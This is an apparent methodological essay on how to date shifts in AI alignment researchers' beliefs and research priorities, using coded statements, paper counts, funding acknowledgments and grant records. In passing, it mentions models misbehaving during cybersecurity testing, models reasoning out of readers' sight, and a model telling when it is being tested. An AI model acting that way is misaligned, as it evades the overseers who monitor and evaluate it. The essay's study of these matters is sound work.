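Two coders can agree on 80 percent of texts without agreeing on any text that takes a side. Suppose each coder marks 90 of 100 texts silent, 5 for and 5 against. If they agree on 80 texts, those must all be texts that both marked silent. Chance agreement would be 81.5 percent, so kappa would be about −0.08. This is a real danger because most alignment writing says nothing direct about tractability. Coders should therefore report kappa both for the whole set and for the texts that at least one of them thought took a side.

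Even good coders make errors that can look like a researcher's change of mind. If someone wrote ten texts against the claim, and each has a 5 percent chance of being miscoded as supporting it, the chance of at least one such error is about 40 percent. Both coders should therefore reread any text that appears to mark a change.

### Dating a change as an interval

A researcher's stated belief changed at some point between their last statement of the old view and their first statement of the new one. If a researcher argued against prosaic work in March 2018 and for it in February 2020, the change can only be dated to that interval. Picking the midpoint would give a more precise date, but no evidence favors it over any other date in the interval.

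Comparing the interval with a grant date shows which came first only if the grant falls outside the interval. If this researcher received a first prosaic grant in June 2020, the stated belief came first, whereas a grant in January 2018 would mean the money did. A grant in May 2019 would fall inside the interval, leaving the order unknown however exact the grant record is. Finding one more post from the middle of the interval would help more than refining the payment date.

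### What six researchers said, and when

Six researchers whose dated statements span several years illustrate this method. They were chosen because they left those statements, which breaks the rule of selecting people blindly, so they can't be treated as representative of the field.

Under strict coding, even Christiano's founding essay of 2016 is coded "silent" on the claim, because he argued that prosaic work was worth starting but left open how far it would get. Some coders would mark it "for", and such disagreements lower kappa. In his debate with Yudkowsky on 14 and 15 September 2021, Christiano argued, according to MIRI's summary, that people essentially had the technology for AGI already and needed only to scale it up. This argument strengthened his premise about how AGI would arrive, but it still didn't address how much alignment work would achieve.

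Yudkowsky's statements are easier to code. In early September 2021, according to the same index, the situation looked "incredibly grim" to him because the field had made almost no progress. On 5 September he told Ngo that alignment was "really actually quite extremely difficult". Both statements count as against. Neither counts in favour of agent foundations, though, since he had no promising ideas of his own either, and he suggested, among other steps, building the capacity to run large machine-learning experiments on alignment in private.

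His later writing suggests the same conclusion but addresses a different claim. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Yudkowsky and Soares, expected human extinction if anyone built superintelligence with anything like current methods. MIRI published the text on its site in February 2025, and it appeared on LessWrong on 5 August. They denied that current methods are sufficient, which is consistent with thinking that more work would help a little.

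Ngo took the other side in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, dated 25 September 2021. He started from the observation that AI had met challenges such as chess with far less generality than people had expected to be necessary. He was optimistic about rewarding agents, probably through human feedback, for doing well on limited tasks, which counts as "for". By 2026, in the essays described earlier, he was criticising the prosaic research strategy and working on agent foundations. The gap of more than four years is far too wide to place his change before or after any particular job or grant. Coding what he wrote in between would narrow it.

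Leike has been consistently optimistic in public since 2022. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from 27 July 2023, covers OpenAI's new Superalignment team, which he co-led and which aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI within four years. Discussing the same effort with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said the approach was "pretty likely going to work". In January 2026 he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that he was more optimistic than ever. He had expressed optimism at least six months before OpenAI announced the team. But if he was ever a sceptic, he stopped being one before this series of statements begins, so it can't date his change of view.

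Hubinger gave numerical estimates, which coders rarely get. At the beginning of 2024 he put the chance that pretraining alone would produce catastrophic misalignment at 5–10 percent, and in an essay published on 27 November 2025 he put it at 1–5 percent. Because an internal version of the essay came earlier, his estimate fell within a period of about 21 months. But he also wrote that he and his co-authors had argued in early 2023 that this kind of misalignment was unlikely, so the lower estimate reflects growing confidence in an argument he had already made.

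In early 2024, he gave higher probabilities to two other routes to catastrophe. He put 10–15 percent on later training bringing out a misaligned character, and 20–25 percent on training for long real-world tasks producing agents that seek power. He did not revise these figures and still considered the second route the most worrying. Plotting only the number he revised would make him look more reassured than he was.

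Steven Byrnes studies the safety of AI that learns as brains do. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) wrote on 4 December that his main concern was the same as in 2019, AI built on a learning algorithm different from and more powerful than those of language models. He rejects the premise of prosaic alignment but does not say how tractable the work is. He noted that he had copied the passage from the previous year's review with minor updates. Copied text is weaker evidence that someone still holds a view than a new argument for it, so coders should mark repeated text separately.

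| Researcher | Earlier statement | Later statement | Change on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 19 Nov 2016: silent, or weakly for | 14–15 Sept 2021: silent | None shown |
| Yudkowsky | Sept 2021: against | Feb 2025: against sufficiency | None shown |
| Ngo | 25 Sept 2021: for | 2026: against the strategy | For to against, within about five years |
| Leike | 2022: for | Jan 2026: for | None in public |
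| Hubinger | Early 2024: silent, gives credences | Nov 2025: for, with doubts about sufficiency | One credence fell, no change of side |
| Byrnes | 2019: silent | 4 Dec 2026: silent | None shown |

Nobody in the table moved from against to for, and the only change was from for to against. This weakly supports the idea that the field's position changed through turnover. The six people in the table kept writing for years, so they are probably more attached to their positions than most. The table's only entry between 2017 and 2020, when much of the change took place, is the year Byrnes began blogging.

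### Explicit changes of mind

Sometimes an author says outright that their view has changed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata wrote that he and much of the field had misread the evidence that neural networks jumble unrelated concepts together. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image-recognition network made sense to the people studying them, but 99 to 100 percent did in a network with ordinary design improvements and the same size and training data. He now thinks the outlook for interpretability may be "far better than I'd feared".

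This is about as strong as textual evidence can be, because it includes the old belief, the new belief and an experimental reason for the change, and the belief is about tractability. But it gives only the latest date by which he had changed his mind. The work took "many months", and finding the earliest date would require the last thing he wrote under the old view. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, which has an obvious interest in good news about interpretability.

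Other announcements are vaguer. In *Why I support prosaic alignment*, Halberstadt (2026) wrote on 29 November that his confidence in the importance of prosaic work had "only gone up recently". One of his arguments was that AI aligned only by prosaic methods had solved the Riemann hypothesis without causing much harm. That proof was nine days old, so this argument can't have moved him before 20 November, though others may have. In the same post, he said he did not expect prosaic methods to carry over to superintelligence that had improved itself. He therefore counts as believing that prosaic work is important but not sufficient, and a single code for "supports prosaic alignment" would not record this distinction.

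### A reason and a date in one document

Institutions also explain their changes in priorities. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. It now favoured research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The publication date is exact, but the change happened "over the past year", so it can only be dated to an interval from about December 2025 to December 2026.

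Lindsey gave two reasons that concern importance. He argued that as models do more of their thinking without writing it down, people who read only their outputs may miss problems, which makes tools for inspecting a model's internal activity more urgent. He also said the company needed to investigate cases in which its models had misbehaved. His other reason concerns tractability. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, he said, but translating internal activity into text was proving tractable. A coder interested in tractability should record only this last reason.

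The reasons researchers gave can also be dated, which helps to test them. Lindsey's example of unwritten reasoning was Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic introduced in November 2026. His examples of misbehaviour included an incident during cybersecurity testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) place that incident no earlier than July in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of that name. Neither example can have started a shift that was already under way in the spring. They may have accelerated it, or they may just have been the most recent examples of an older worry.

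Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar pivot a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), published on 1 December 2025, also said that the pivot had happened "over the past year". Neel Nanda gave a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, and began with a case study that had influenced him, Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested. Anthropic had released that model on 29 September 2025, so this influence, too, came late in the pivot he was explaining.

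DeepMind's team changed its view 367 days before Anthropic's, judging by publication dates, but given the intervals, the two teams could have changed almost together at the end of 2025 or nearly two years apart. Both changes were shifts within prosaic alignment, so they illustrate the method but don't date the earlier turn away from theory.

### Where the written record misleads

People usually write about a decision after they make it. Joe Carlsmith had worked full-time at Open Philanthropy since early 2019, on a team that examined the beliefs behind its priorities. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) set out his views on safety researchers working at AI companies. He published it on 3 November, three days after his last day at the funder and about two weeks before he started at Anthropic. He showed the post to both organisations' communications staff before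 publishing, though he said he spoke only for himself. He may have held these views for years, but an investigator with only this text would date them after the job decision.

Some changes of belief leave no record of the original view. Herd and cousin_it (2026) wrote *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* by exchanging statements in private and revising them until both were satisfied. They reported that they had convinced each other on many points, but published only the final pair. MIRI's 2021 logs are unusually valuable because MIRI deliberately left them raw, so readers can see what each person said before hearing the reply.

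Researchers who wrote nothing about a claim are harder to account for. If 30 of 100 researchers write in favour of it, 10 write against it and 60 say nothing, then 75 percent of those who took a side favour it, but the true share among all 100 could be anywhere from 30 to 90 percent. Company researchers may need permission to publish, and people seldom write essays to defend what their colleagues already assume. As prosaic work became normal, some of its supporters probably stopped arguing for it, so the number of favourable texts could have fallen while belief rose.

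Prolific authors also distort the count. If one researcher writes 60 texts for the claim and four others write 10 each against it, 60 percent of the texts are favourable but only 20 percent of the people are. Coding each person once per period, such as half a year, corrects for this.

People who leave the field make the timing of beliefs hardest to measure, because most of them stop writing about it. Wentworth's Alice, for example, would write a few sceptical posts and then stop. If the investigator drops her when the posts end, average opinion rises only because she left. If the investigator carries her last view forward, the average includes someone who no longer works in the field. It is better to record departures separately and calculate the average both ways.

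### Coding by language model

Reading every relevant post by hand would take months, so a language model is the obvious choice for coding them. In *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) tested a model far less capable than current ones on tweets and news articles, with tasks that included classifying stance. The model was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than paid online workers, and it was more consistent than trained annotators.

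A model that is accurate on average can still lead to a wrong conclusion, because its mistakes can all lean the same way. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 annotation tasks from published social science with 18 models. Even the best models' labels led to a wrong statistical conclusion for about one in three hypotheses. Seemingly harmless choices, such as the wording of the instructions, could change the result. An investigator should therefore fix the model and the instructions in advance, and have people code a random sample of the same texts to estimate the model's errors.

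The worst risk in using a language model to date beliefs is that its training data may cover what happened next. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, found that information about later events affected models' output even when the task was to judge from older information, both in identifying business risks from company earnings calls and in predicting election winners from candidates' biographies. Instructions to ignore later events did not reliably prevent this. In alignment, a model trained on Ngo's 2026 essays might overstate the doubt in his 2021 document. Such errors would make people seem to have always held their present views, hiding some changes of belief and dating others too early.

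Removing names and dates from the texts may help. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated by GPT Sentiment Analysis* (Glasserman and Lin, 2023) found that trading on the model's readings of headlines did better when company names were replaced, even for years covered by its training data. Glasserman and Lin concluded that the model's prior information about a company was interfering with its reading of the headline. A well-known essay is harder to disguise than a headline, since a model may recognise it from a few sentences.

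A more direct test is to give the model the same passage several times with different dates and authors attached. If the code changes, the model is responding to something other than the words. The model should also quote the sentence on which it based each code, so that a person can check it. Knowing what happened later can bias the checkers too, so they should see the passages without names or dates.

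## Counting papers by topic and by funder

Papers are easier to date than opinions, and a large collection of them shows how a field divided its work among topics each year. Authors often name their funders, so the same collection can be used to track both topics and funding over time. Both series contain errors that look like changes in the field, and some of the worst fall in the years when research was shifting toward prosaic alignment.

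### Building a map of the field

To map a field from its publications, an investigator chooses where to search, decides which publications belong to the field, sorts them by topic, and calculates each topic's share of each year's total. This kind of counting is called bibliometrics. Each of these choices can change when a shift between topics appears to have happened.

The choice of sources affects the count because theorists publish mostly on the Alignment Forum and experimenters mostly in slower outlets. A count of conference papers will therefore date prosaic work late and omit most of agent foundations. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed mainly peer-reviewed research. They found 2,666 papers in two databases and another 117 by following citations from influential papers, then kept 383 of the total. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and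 outliers. They acknowledge that they excluded forum posts, so their collection would show little of the alignment field's change of direction.

It is hard to decide which papers belong to the field. A search for "AI alignment" mostly finds papers written after the phrase caught on, so the results partly reflect when people adopted the phrase. Following citations avoids that problem but misses more of the early papers. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started from about 350 papers, collected some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and kept the 3,000 or so that a language model confidently classified as AI safety. A paper from 2020 can't cite a starting paper from 2023, so it is less likely to be included. The creator admits that the database is missing papers, especially from 2020 and 2021. A chart drawn from it would tend to show growth even if the field had produced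 the same number of papers every year.

The choice of topics can also change the apparent date of the prosaic turn. Many researchers study adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make an AI system fail. An investigator could count this work as prosaic alignment or as ordinary machine learning. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, found that robustness research, most of it about adversarial examples, began growing rapidly around 2017. Counting it as alignment therefore makes the turn look early.

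Finally, a topic's share can fall without anyone abandoning it. If theorists publish 40 papers every year while prosaic researchers go from 40 a year to 360, theory's share of the field drops from 50 percent to 10 percent. It is therefore best to report counts alongside shares.

### The alignment literature up to 2022

Of these maps, only the one by Kirchner and colleagues centres on the alignment community's own writing. They collected blogs, books, newsletters, interview transcripts and wikis, but drew the map from the two largest sources, 2,138 posts on the Alignment Forum and 707 papers on arXiv, where machine-learning researchers post preprints. The number of articles per year rose from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022, partly because the forum opened in 2018.

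To compare the texts, Kirchner and colleagues used a language model called SPECTER, which converts a paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers. Texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. Forum posts often lack abstracts, so they used the first two to five paragraphs instead. They then sorted the texts into groups with k-means, a standard algorithm. Researchers choose the number of groups, and the algorithm places that many centres among the texts. It assigns each text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its texts, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. Kirchner and colleagues chose five groups and acknowledged that the choice was partly subjective.

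They named the groups afterwards by looking at who wrote most in each, and checked the names against the most common words.

| Cluster | Subject | Texts | Articles by its five most prolific authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | Formal and conceptual basis of alignment | 988 | 444 |
| Value alignment | Human preferences and how to respect them | 670 | 165 |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | 75 |
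| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment | 567 | 163 |
| AI governance | Politics, economics and ethics of advanced AI | 383 | 70 |

(The clusters add up to 3,201 texts, 356 more than the two sources are supposed to contain, so any shares calculated from them are approximate.)

The dates of the texts traced a path across the map from the foundations cluster, so Kirchner and colleagues called that cluster the historical origin of the field. This supports the usual account of the turn, in which theory came first and applied work later. It does not date the turn, partly because no cluster corresponds to prosaic alignment. Tool alignment and agent alignment come closest, but the leading authors in agent alignment include robotics researchers such as Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel. Value alignment is a mixture, and its most prolific authors include Christiano and Rohin Shah. Forum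 posts and preprints also tended to occupy different parts of the map, so the clusters partly reflect where people published.

The last column of the table is another reason for caution. Five people wrote up to 45 percent of the foundations texts, compared with at most 13 percent in tool alignment (the true figures are lower if they wrote some together). If two of the five had stopped posting, the theoretical share of the field would have fallen noticeably without any wider change of opinion. This is a realistic worry because two of them, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, worked at MIRI. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) noted that MIRI had decided by early 2020 not to publish most of its work, for security reasons. A publication count can't distinguish a theorist who has switched to prosaic work from one who has stopped publishing.

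### A fall in papers that never happened

In the first version of Kirchner and colleagues' data, the number of arXiv papers dropped sharply after 2019 while forum posts kept increasing. Most applied work was on arXiv, so it seemed to shrink as theory grew. Taken at face value, this would suggest that the prosaic turn had reversed, and someone could easily have attributed the change to a funder's decision that year.

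Kirchner and colleagues became suspicious of the fall in papers because the forum showed none. The cause was how they had gathered the papers. They had started with a bibliography that two other researchers compiled systematically in 2020, then added later papers from other reading lists, a newsletter and their own searches, so the later years lacked the same systematic coverage.

To find the missing papers, they trained a classifier on SPECTER's numbers to distinguish the alignment papers they already had from 1,679 other papers that those papers cited. Given one held-out paper of each kind, it would score the alignment paper higher about 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It also reliably rejected 1,000 papers on quantum physics and accepted posts from the Alignment Forum. They then ran it on every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence section and kept those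 that scored above a threshold, which added 4,621 papers, more than six times as many as they had started with. With these included, the fall disappeared and arXiv papers increased about as fast as forum posts, while the original five clusters stayed where they were.

The correction shows convincingly that the fall was an error, but the new upward curve is less reliable. A classifier that ranks one pair in four the wrong way round will accept some ordinary AI papers, and it will accept more of them as the section it searches grows. Suppose it wrongly accepts 5 percent of ordinary papers. If the section grows from 2,000 ordinary papers a year to 10,000, the number wrongly counted as alignment papers rises from 100 to 500, and the chart shows this as growth in alignment research. People could check for this by reading a random sample of accepted and rejected papers from each year to estimate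 that year's error rate.

Comparing paper counts with grants is especially risky for the last few years of a hand-assembled collection, because those years have the poorest coverage. Here, the resulting error was large enough to reverse the trend.

### What broader definitions do to the total

Juric and colleagues searched three databases for keywords and adjusted the searches until about 90 percent of a sample of results were relevant. They found strong growth since 2015, driven mainly by interpretability. But they defined the field so broadly that the journal with the most technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and 929 papers had fuzzy systems among their keywords. Checking the relevance of results also doesn't show which relevant papers a search missed. Their search for value alignment, for example, required the word "ethics", so it would miss any technical paper that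 didn't use it.

Toner and Acharya, who worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, started from a map that groups papers by who cites whom. They used keywords to pick out 42 groups, then read titles and abstracts to narrow these to eight on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. The eight contained 15,197 papers, less than 1 percent of AI research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that helped to start the prosaic agenda, was in a ninth group, along with Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Toner and Acharya described this group separately because little of it was technical research on a particular topic.

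CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) later trained a classifier on a wider definition that includes bias, fairness and the testing of deployed systems. The definition excludes research agendas, so the Soares and Fallenstein agenda would not count, and papers that mainly reframe a problem are less likely to qualify. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* gives about 45,000 safety articles for 2018 to 2023. The annual number grew by 312 percent, but safety was still only about 2 percent of AI research because all AI research was growing too. The previous edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, gave about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022, also about 2 percent of AI research.

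Combining these editions into one long series would be a mistake. The share of safety articles with American authors was 40 percent in the first edition, 30 percent in the second, and 21 percent in the latest, ETO's *AI safety* page for 2019 to 2024. The second edition's share works out to 13,500 American articles out of 45,000, but the latest edition has only 11,829, even though its period replaces 2018 with a busier year. The fall must come from a change in the data. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate data on authors' affiliations, which is probably the main reason.

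### Safety papers at three machine-learning conferences

The most detailed yearly figures come from *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, which covers all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading conferences: NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025, and ICML and ICLR from 2019 to 2026. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to put it in one of four classes: AI safety (work on frontier systems and misalignment); truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers as AI safety and then sorted them into 17 topics.

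| Conference year | Safety share | Papers classed as safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The growth is unmistakable, but its date depends on how we define its start. The share first clearly exceeded 1 percent in 2023, rose most steeply in 2024, and first exceeded half its 2026 level in 2025. An investigator who chose among these dates after seeing the grant records could make the growth in papers appear to come before or after a grant programme.

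Conference dates also lag behind the work. Authors submitted their papers for the three 2024 conferences between about September 2023 and May 2024, so much of the research behind that year's jump took place in the year or so after the release of ChatGPT. That timing fits a common cause, but it also fits the simpler possibility that safety papers multiplied because papers on language models did. According to ETO, research on large language models grew by 886 percent between 2019 and 2024. Safety's share of language-model papers would be more informative than its share of all papers.

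Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Papers on dangerous capabilities, deception and monitoring grew from almost nothing. Over the whole period, interpretability had 657 papers and alignment training 457, while agent foundations had 27, or about 1 percent. In the map by Kirchner and colleagues, the foundations cluster has about 31 percent of the texts. The two collections cover different years and define their topics differently, but most of the gap must come from where theorists publish. The conference papers show when safety became a normal subject in mainstream machine learning, but they can't show when the turn away from agent foundations happened, because that topic never had a large share of these conferences.

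The classifier also adds uncertainty, mostly in the early years. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* describes the boundary between safety and its neighbouring classes as inherently fuzzy, and the model's reasoning for every paper is public so that others can check it. Small errors matter in 2019, which has only nine safety papers. If the model wrongly counted just 0.3 percent of that year's other papers as safety, about eight of the nine would be mistakes. If it missed nine real ones, the true growth in safety's share would be half of the reported 25-fold. A 2026 model may well miss early safety papers because their abstracts predate today's vocabulary. An error of eight or nine papers would hardly affect the 2026 count of 999.

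### Why a topic's share is not a measure of belief

Researchers can choose a topic because it interests them or because it is funded, so a paper is evidence of what its authors worked on, not of what they thought most tractable. Toner and Acharya found that much of the research in their reward-learning groups seemed to have aims other than alignment, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. Whether work on a technique counts as alignment research or product development can therefore depend on the laboratory doing it.

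Authors can also move into the field by rewriting an abstract. Someone who has studied adversarial examples for years may start calling the work AI safety once reviewers care about the subject. A classifier that reads only titles and abstracts would then count their new papers as safety papers, although the research is the same as before.

Some topics also yield more papers than others for the same amount of work. If a field has equal numbers of theorists and prosaic researchers, and each theorist writes one paper a year while each prosaic researcher writes two, prosaic work makes up 67 percent of the papers. If better software then lets the prosaic researchers write four a year, their share rises to 80 percent, even though nobody has joined, left or changed their mind. Wentworth's complaint that funders reward visible progress also applies to paper counts, because they measure visible progress.

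A few papers also change beliefs. The InstructGPT results were evidence that prosaic methods worked, and some researchers changed their minds after reading them. Most of the hundreds of later papers responded to a change that had already begun. A yearly count weights all these papers equally, so the number of papers might rise before or after belief does, even if the evidence account is correct.

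### Who paid for the papers

A funding acknowledgment names who paid for or supported the work in a paper. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a program to search the first page and acknowledgments of each safety paper for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was an employer, a source of support or a passing mention. Of about 2,300 papers with retrievable text, about 600 had a confirmed link to a name on the list. Authors credited Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8.

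Most of the 600 links therefore don't involve an acknowledged grant from any of these three. Many connect a paper to a researcher's employer. Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. If each paper is counted only for the organisation that led it, MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, comes first with 48, followed by Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. But the computer program that chose the lead organisation favoured non-profit and academic organisations over companies, as the study's creators point out, so the second ranking understates the companies' role.

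Even a correct acknowledgment leaves out much of what a timing study needs. Kirchner and colleagues thank the "Longterm Future Fund" for supporting two of the five authors, but give no amount or date. A program that searched only for "Long-Term Future Fund" would also miss the credit. Missing amounts and grant numbers are common across science, according to *Getting to the bottom of research funding*, which also lists misspelled funder names and authors' imperfect memories among the problems.

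A funding acknowledgment carries the date of its paper, which may appear years after the money arrived. Sattari, Bae and colleagues (2022), in *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output*, followed people employed on biomedical grants in the United States. An extra $100,000 led to about 0.8 more papers over the next three years, with more than half of the effect in the third year. Machine-learning researchers publish faster than biologists, so the delay in alignment is probably shorter. Still, a funder first named in papers from 2021 may have started paying well before then.

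### How often acknowledgments are missing or wrong

The most thorough check comes from Grassano, Rotolo and colleagues (2016), in *Funding Data from Publication Acknowledgements*. They read 7,510 cancer papers by researchers in the UK and recorded by hand every funder named. Of these papers, 52 percent named at least one. They then emailed a sample of authors whose papers named no funder, and estimated from the replies that fewer than 3 percent of all the papers had outside funding but mentioned none of it. Fewer than two in five of the authors emailed replied, and those who had forgotten to credit a funder may have been less willing to answer.

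That low figure covers only papers that omit all their funders. Omitting one particular funder is much more common, and it is the error that matters when tracking Open Philanthropy. Grassano and colleagues list three earlier studies that each started from papers a particular programme had supported. Between 53 and 75 percent of those papers included a funding acknowledgment, so at least a quarter did not credit the programme. If AI safety authors omitted Open Philanthropy at the same rates, it would have funded between 160 and 226 papers rather than the 120 counted.

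Customs for acknowledging funders also differ between subjects. In figures that Grassano and colleagues compiled, authors named a funder in 94 percent of papers in the biology journal *Cell* and in 3 percent of those in *Mind*, a philosophy journal. Philosophers receive fewer grants, but they may also be less used to mentioning them. Agent foundations is closer to philosophy and mathematics than to biology, and forum posts have no standard place for an acknowledgment. Comparing how often theorists and experimenters credit Open Philanthropy would therefore make its support look more tilted toward experimental work than it was.

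Researchers' nationality also affects how often papers name a funder. *Funding acknowledgment analysis* (2016) cites a finding that more than 70 percent of Chinese papers from 2009 carried a funding acknowledgment, compared with 43 percent of all papers in Web of Science, a large database of journals. As more Chinese researchers publish on safety, the proportion of papers with a named funder could rise even if nobody's funding changed.

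Databases save the trouble of reading each paper but add mistakes of their own. For the cancer papers, Web of Science listed the funders incorrectly in about 32 percent of cases, and the medical database PubMed did so in about 75 percent. *Linking Global Science Funding to Research Publications* (2026) compared Web of Science with two newer databases, OpenAlex and Dimensions, using millions of papers. Paired databases shared at least one funder for 88 or 89 percent of papers, but one contained every funder listed in the other for only 64 to 80 percent, depending on the pair and the direction of the comparison. *Searching by grant number* describes a search for every paper that credited one grant from the American National Institutes of Health. No single database had them all, and the agency's official list had 87 percent.

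Databases can create a false starting date for a funder's support. Leiden Madtrics' *To Count or not to Count* explains that Web of Science holds very few funding acknowledgments from before 2008, because it began collecting them that year. A chart of almost any older funder's papers would therefore seem to show its support for science beginning in 2008.

### Growth outside the tracked funders

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the conferences had a link to a tracked organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable text (16 percent) had one. Linked papers increased by 145 and unlinked papers by 800, so about 85 percent of the growth came from papers with no visible link to a tracked organisation or funder.

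Nine papers are too few to support a percentage, but the same data allow a better comparison. Across all the years before 2026, roughly 450 of 1,350 papers had a link, or about a third, which is twice the share in 2026. Missed links can't easily explain the difference. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* estimates that it overlooked around 10 percent of affiliations, and adding a tenth to the 2026 figure would raise it only to about 17 percent.

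A more serious objection is that grants also help people write papers that don't acknowledge them. When Sattari and colleagues counted only papers that acknowledged the grant, the effect of an extra $100,000 fell from 0.8 papers to 0.12. The other papers came from people who had worked on the grant, including students and staff, and many probably had little to do with the funded project. If the same ratio held in AI safety, the 120 papers that acknowledge Open Philanthropy would imply that its money produced about 800, or 35 percent of the total. That estimate is almost certainly too high, since many of the additional papers would be on other subjects. Even so, it leaves about 1,500 safety papers that Open Philanthropy's money did not produce.

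Most of the people who wrote safety papers in 2026 seem to have had no grant from any philanthropist on the list. This does not fit well with a simple account in which philanthropists paid for prosaic research and researchers took it up for the money. But the conferences accepted only 114 safety papers between 2019 and 2022, when much of the alignment community's turn to prosaic research took place, and philanthropic money could have had a large effect on so small a field. Early grants may also have established topics that other people later took up at their own expense. Some support is indirect. MATS has received money from Open Philanthropy, so a paper that credits only MATS may also have had indirect support from Open Philanthropy.

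Papers with no link to a philanthropist may still have been shaped by incentives. The people who wrote them drew salaries or stipends, mostly from universities, government agencies and companies that are not on the list. Grassano and colleagues found that when authors named no funder, the most common explanation was that their employer had paid. Acknowledgments are therefore worst at recording wages, the kind of money most relevant to the incentive account. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes most safety papers as coming from people playing an academic game, in which novelty and citations lead to good jobs. That is the impression of someone who had been in the field for about a month, but it could be true even if philanthropists had made no grants.

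Conference records could help test whether careerism explains the growth in academic safety research. ICLR makes rejected submissions public as well as accepted ones, so an investigator could compare the acceptance rates of safety papers and other papers in each year. If safety papers became easier to get accepted and submissions of them rose a year later, that would suggest that researchers were responding to the reward. Careerism would be a poor explanation if submissions rose while safety papers were still accepted at a below-average rate. Company researchers have no equivalent record of rejected work, and the best evidence of their incentives is when the companies hired them.

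## Dating the grants and the jobs

Companies seldom announce when they hire a safety researcher, but foundations publish many of their grants, usually with an amount and a month. Grants are still harder to date than they appear, because the amount may be what the foundation promised, awarded or paid, and the month may refer to any of those steps.

### Building a series of grants

The most useful records list each grant separately, with its sum, recipient and date. A funder's yearly total is quicker to collect, but researchers can't break it down by research direction or exclude irrelevant grants.

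The most ambitious collection is Trace, a database released in 2026 by Manifund, a platform for funding projects in public. According to *Announcing Trace*, it covers $2.8 billion of AI safety funding in more than 4,500 grants, going back to 2003. Where a funder reports nothing, Manifund enters a rough estimate and marks it as one. Individual grants make up only 9 percent of the $47 million in the database for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The rest is in lump sums, which an investigator should remove before trying to date a change in funding direction. Manifund also warns that AI assigned most of the cause-area labels and that some may be wrong.

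Funders can promise much more than they pay out. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes by late September 2026 but had paid out about $200 million, according to press figures that Manifund cites.

Some promised grants are never paid, and others have to be returned. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the FTX Future Fund, a foundation tied to a cryptocurrency exchange, gave about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022, though possibly less, because the fund may not have paid all of its grants. The exchange went bankrupt on 11 November, and recipients had to return many donations made after 11 August. ChatGPT was released 19 days after the bankruptcy, so a sudden change in funding around that time may have nothing to do with ChatGPT.

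Money can also pass through several funders before it reaches a researcher. Open Philanthropy (2017) reports that it gave the Future of Life Institute $1,186,000 in 2015 towards the institute's call for proposals. Adding up both organisations' grants would count that money twice. The Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly makes small grants, got about 40 percent of its 2022 funding from Open Philanthropy. Recipients' announcements can also duplicate funders' records. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, for example, combines commitments from several funders that may also list their own shares.

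When a grant passes through intermediaries, counting only the last transfer avoids counting the same money more than once. The date of that transfer is also closest to when the money could have influenced a researcher. The date of the first transfer is better evidence of when the original funder made its decision, so it belongs in a separate series.

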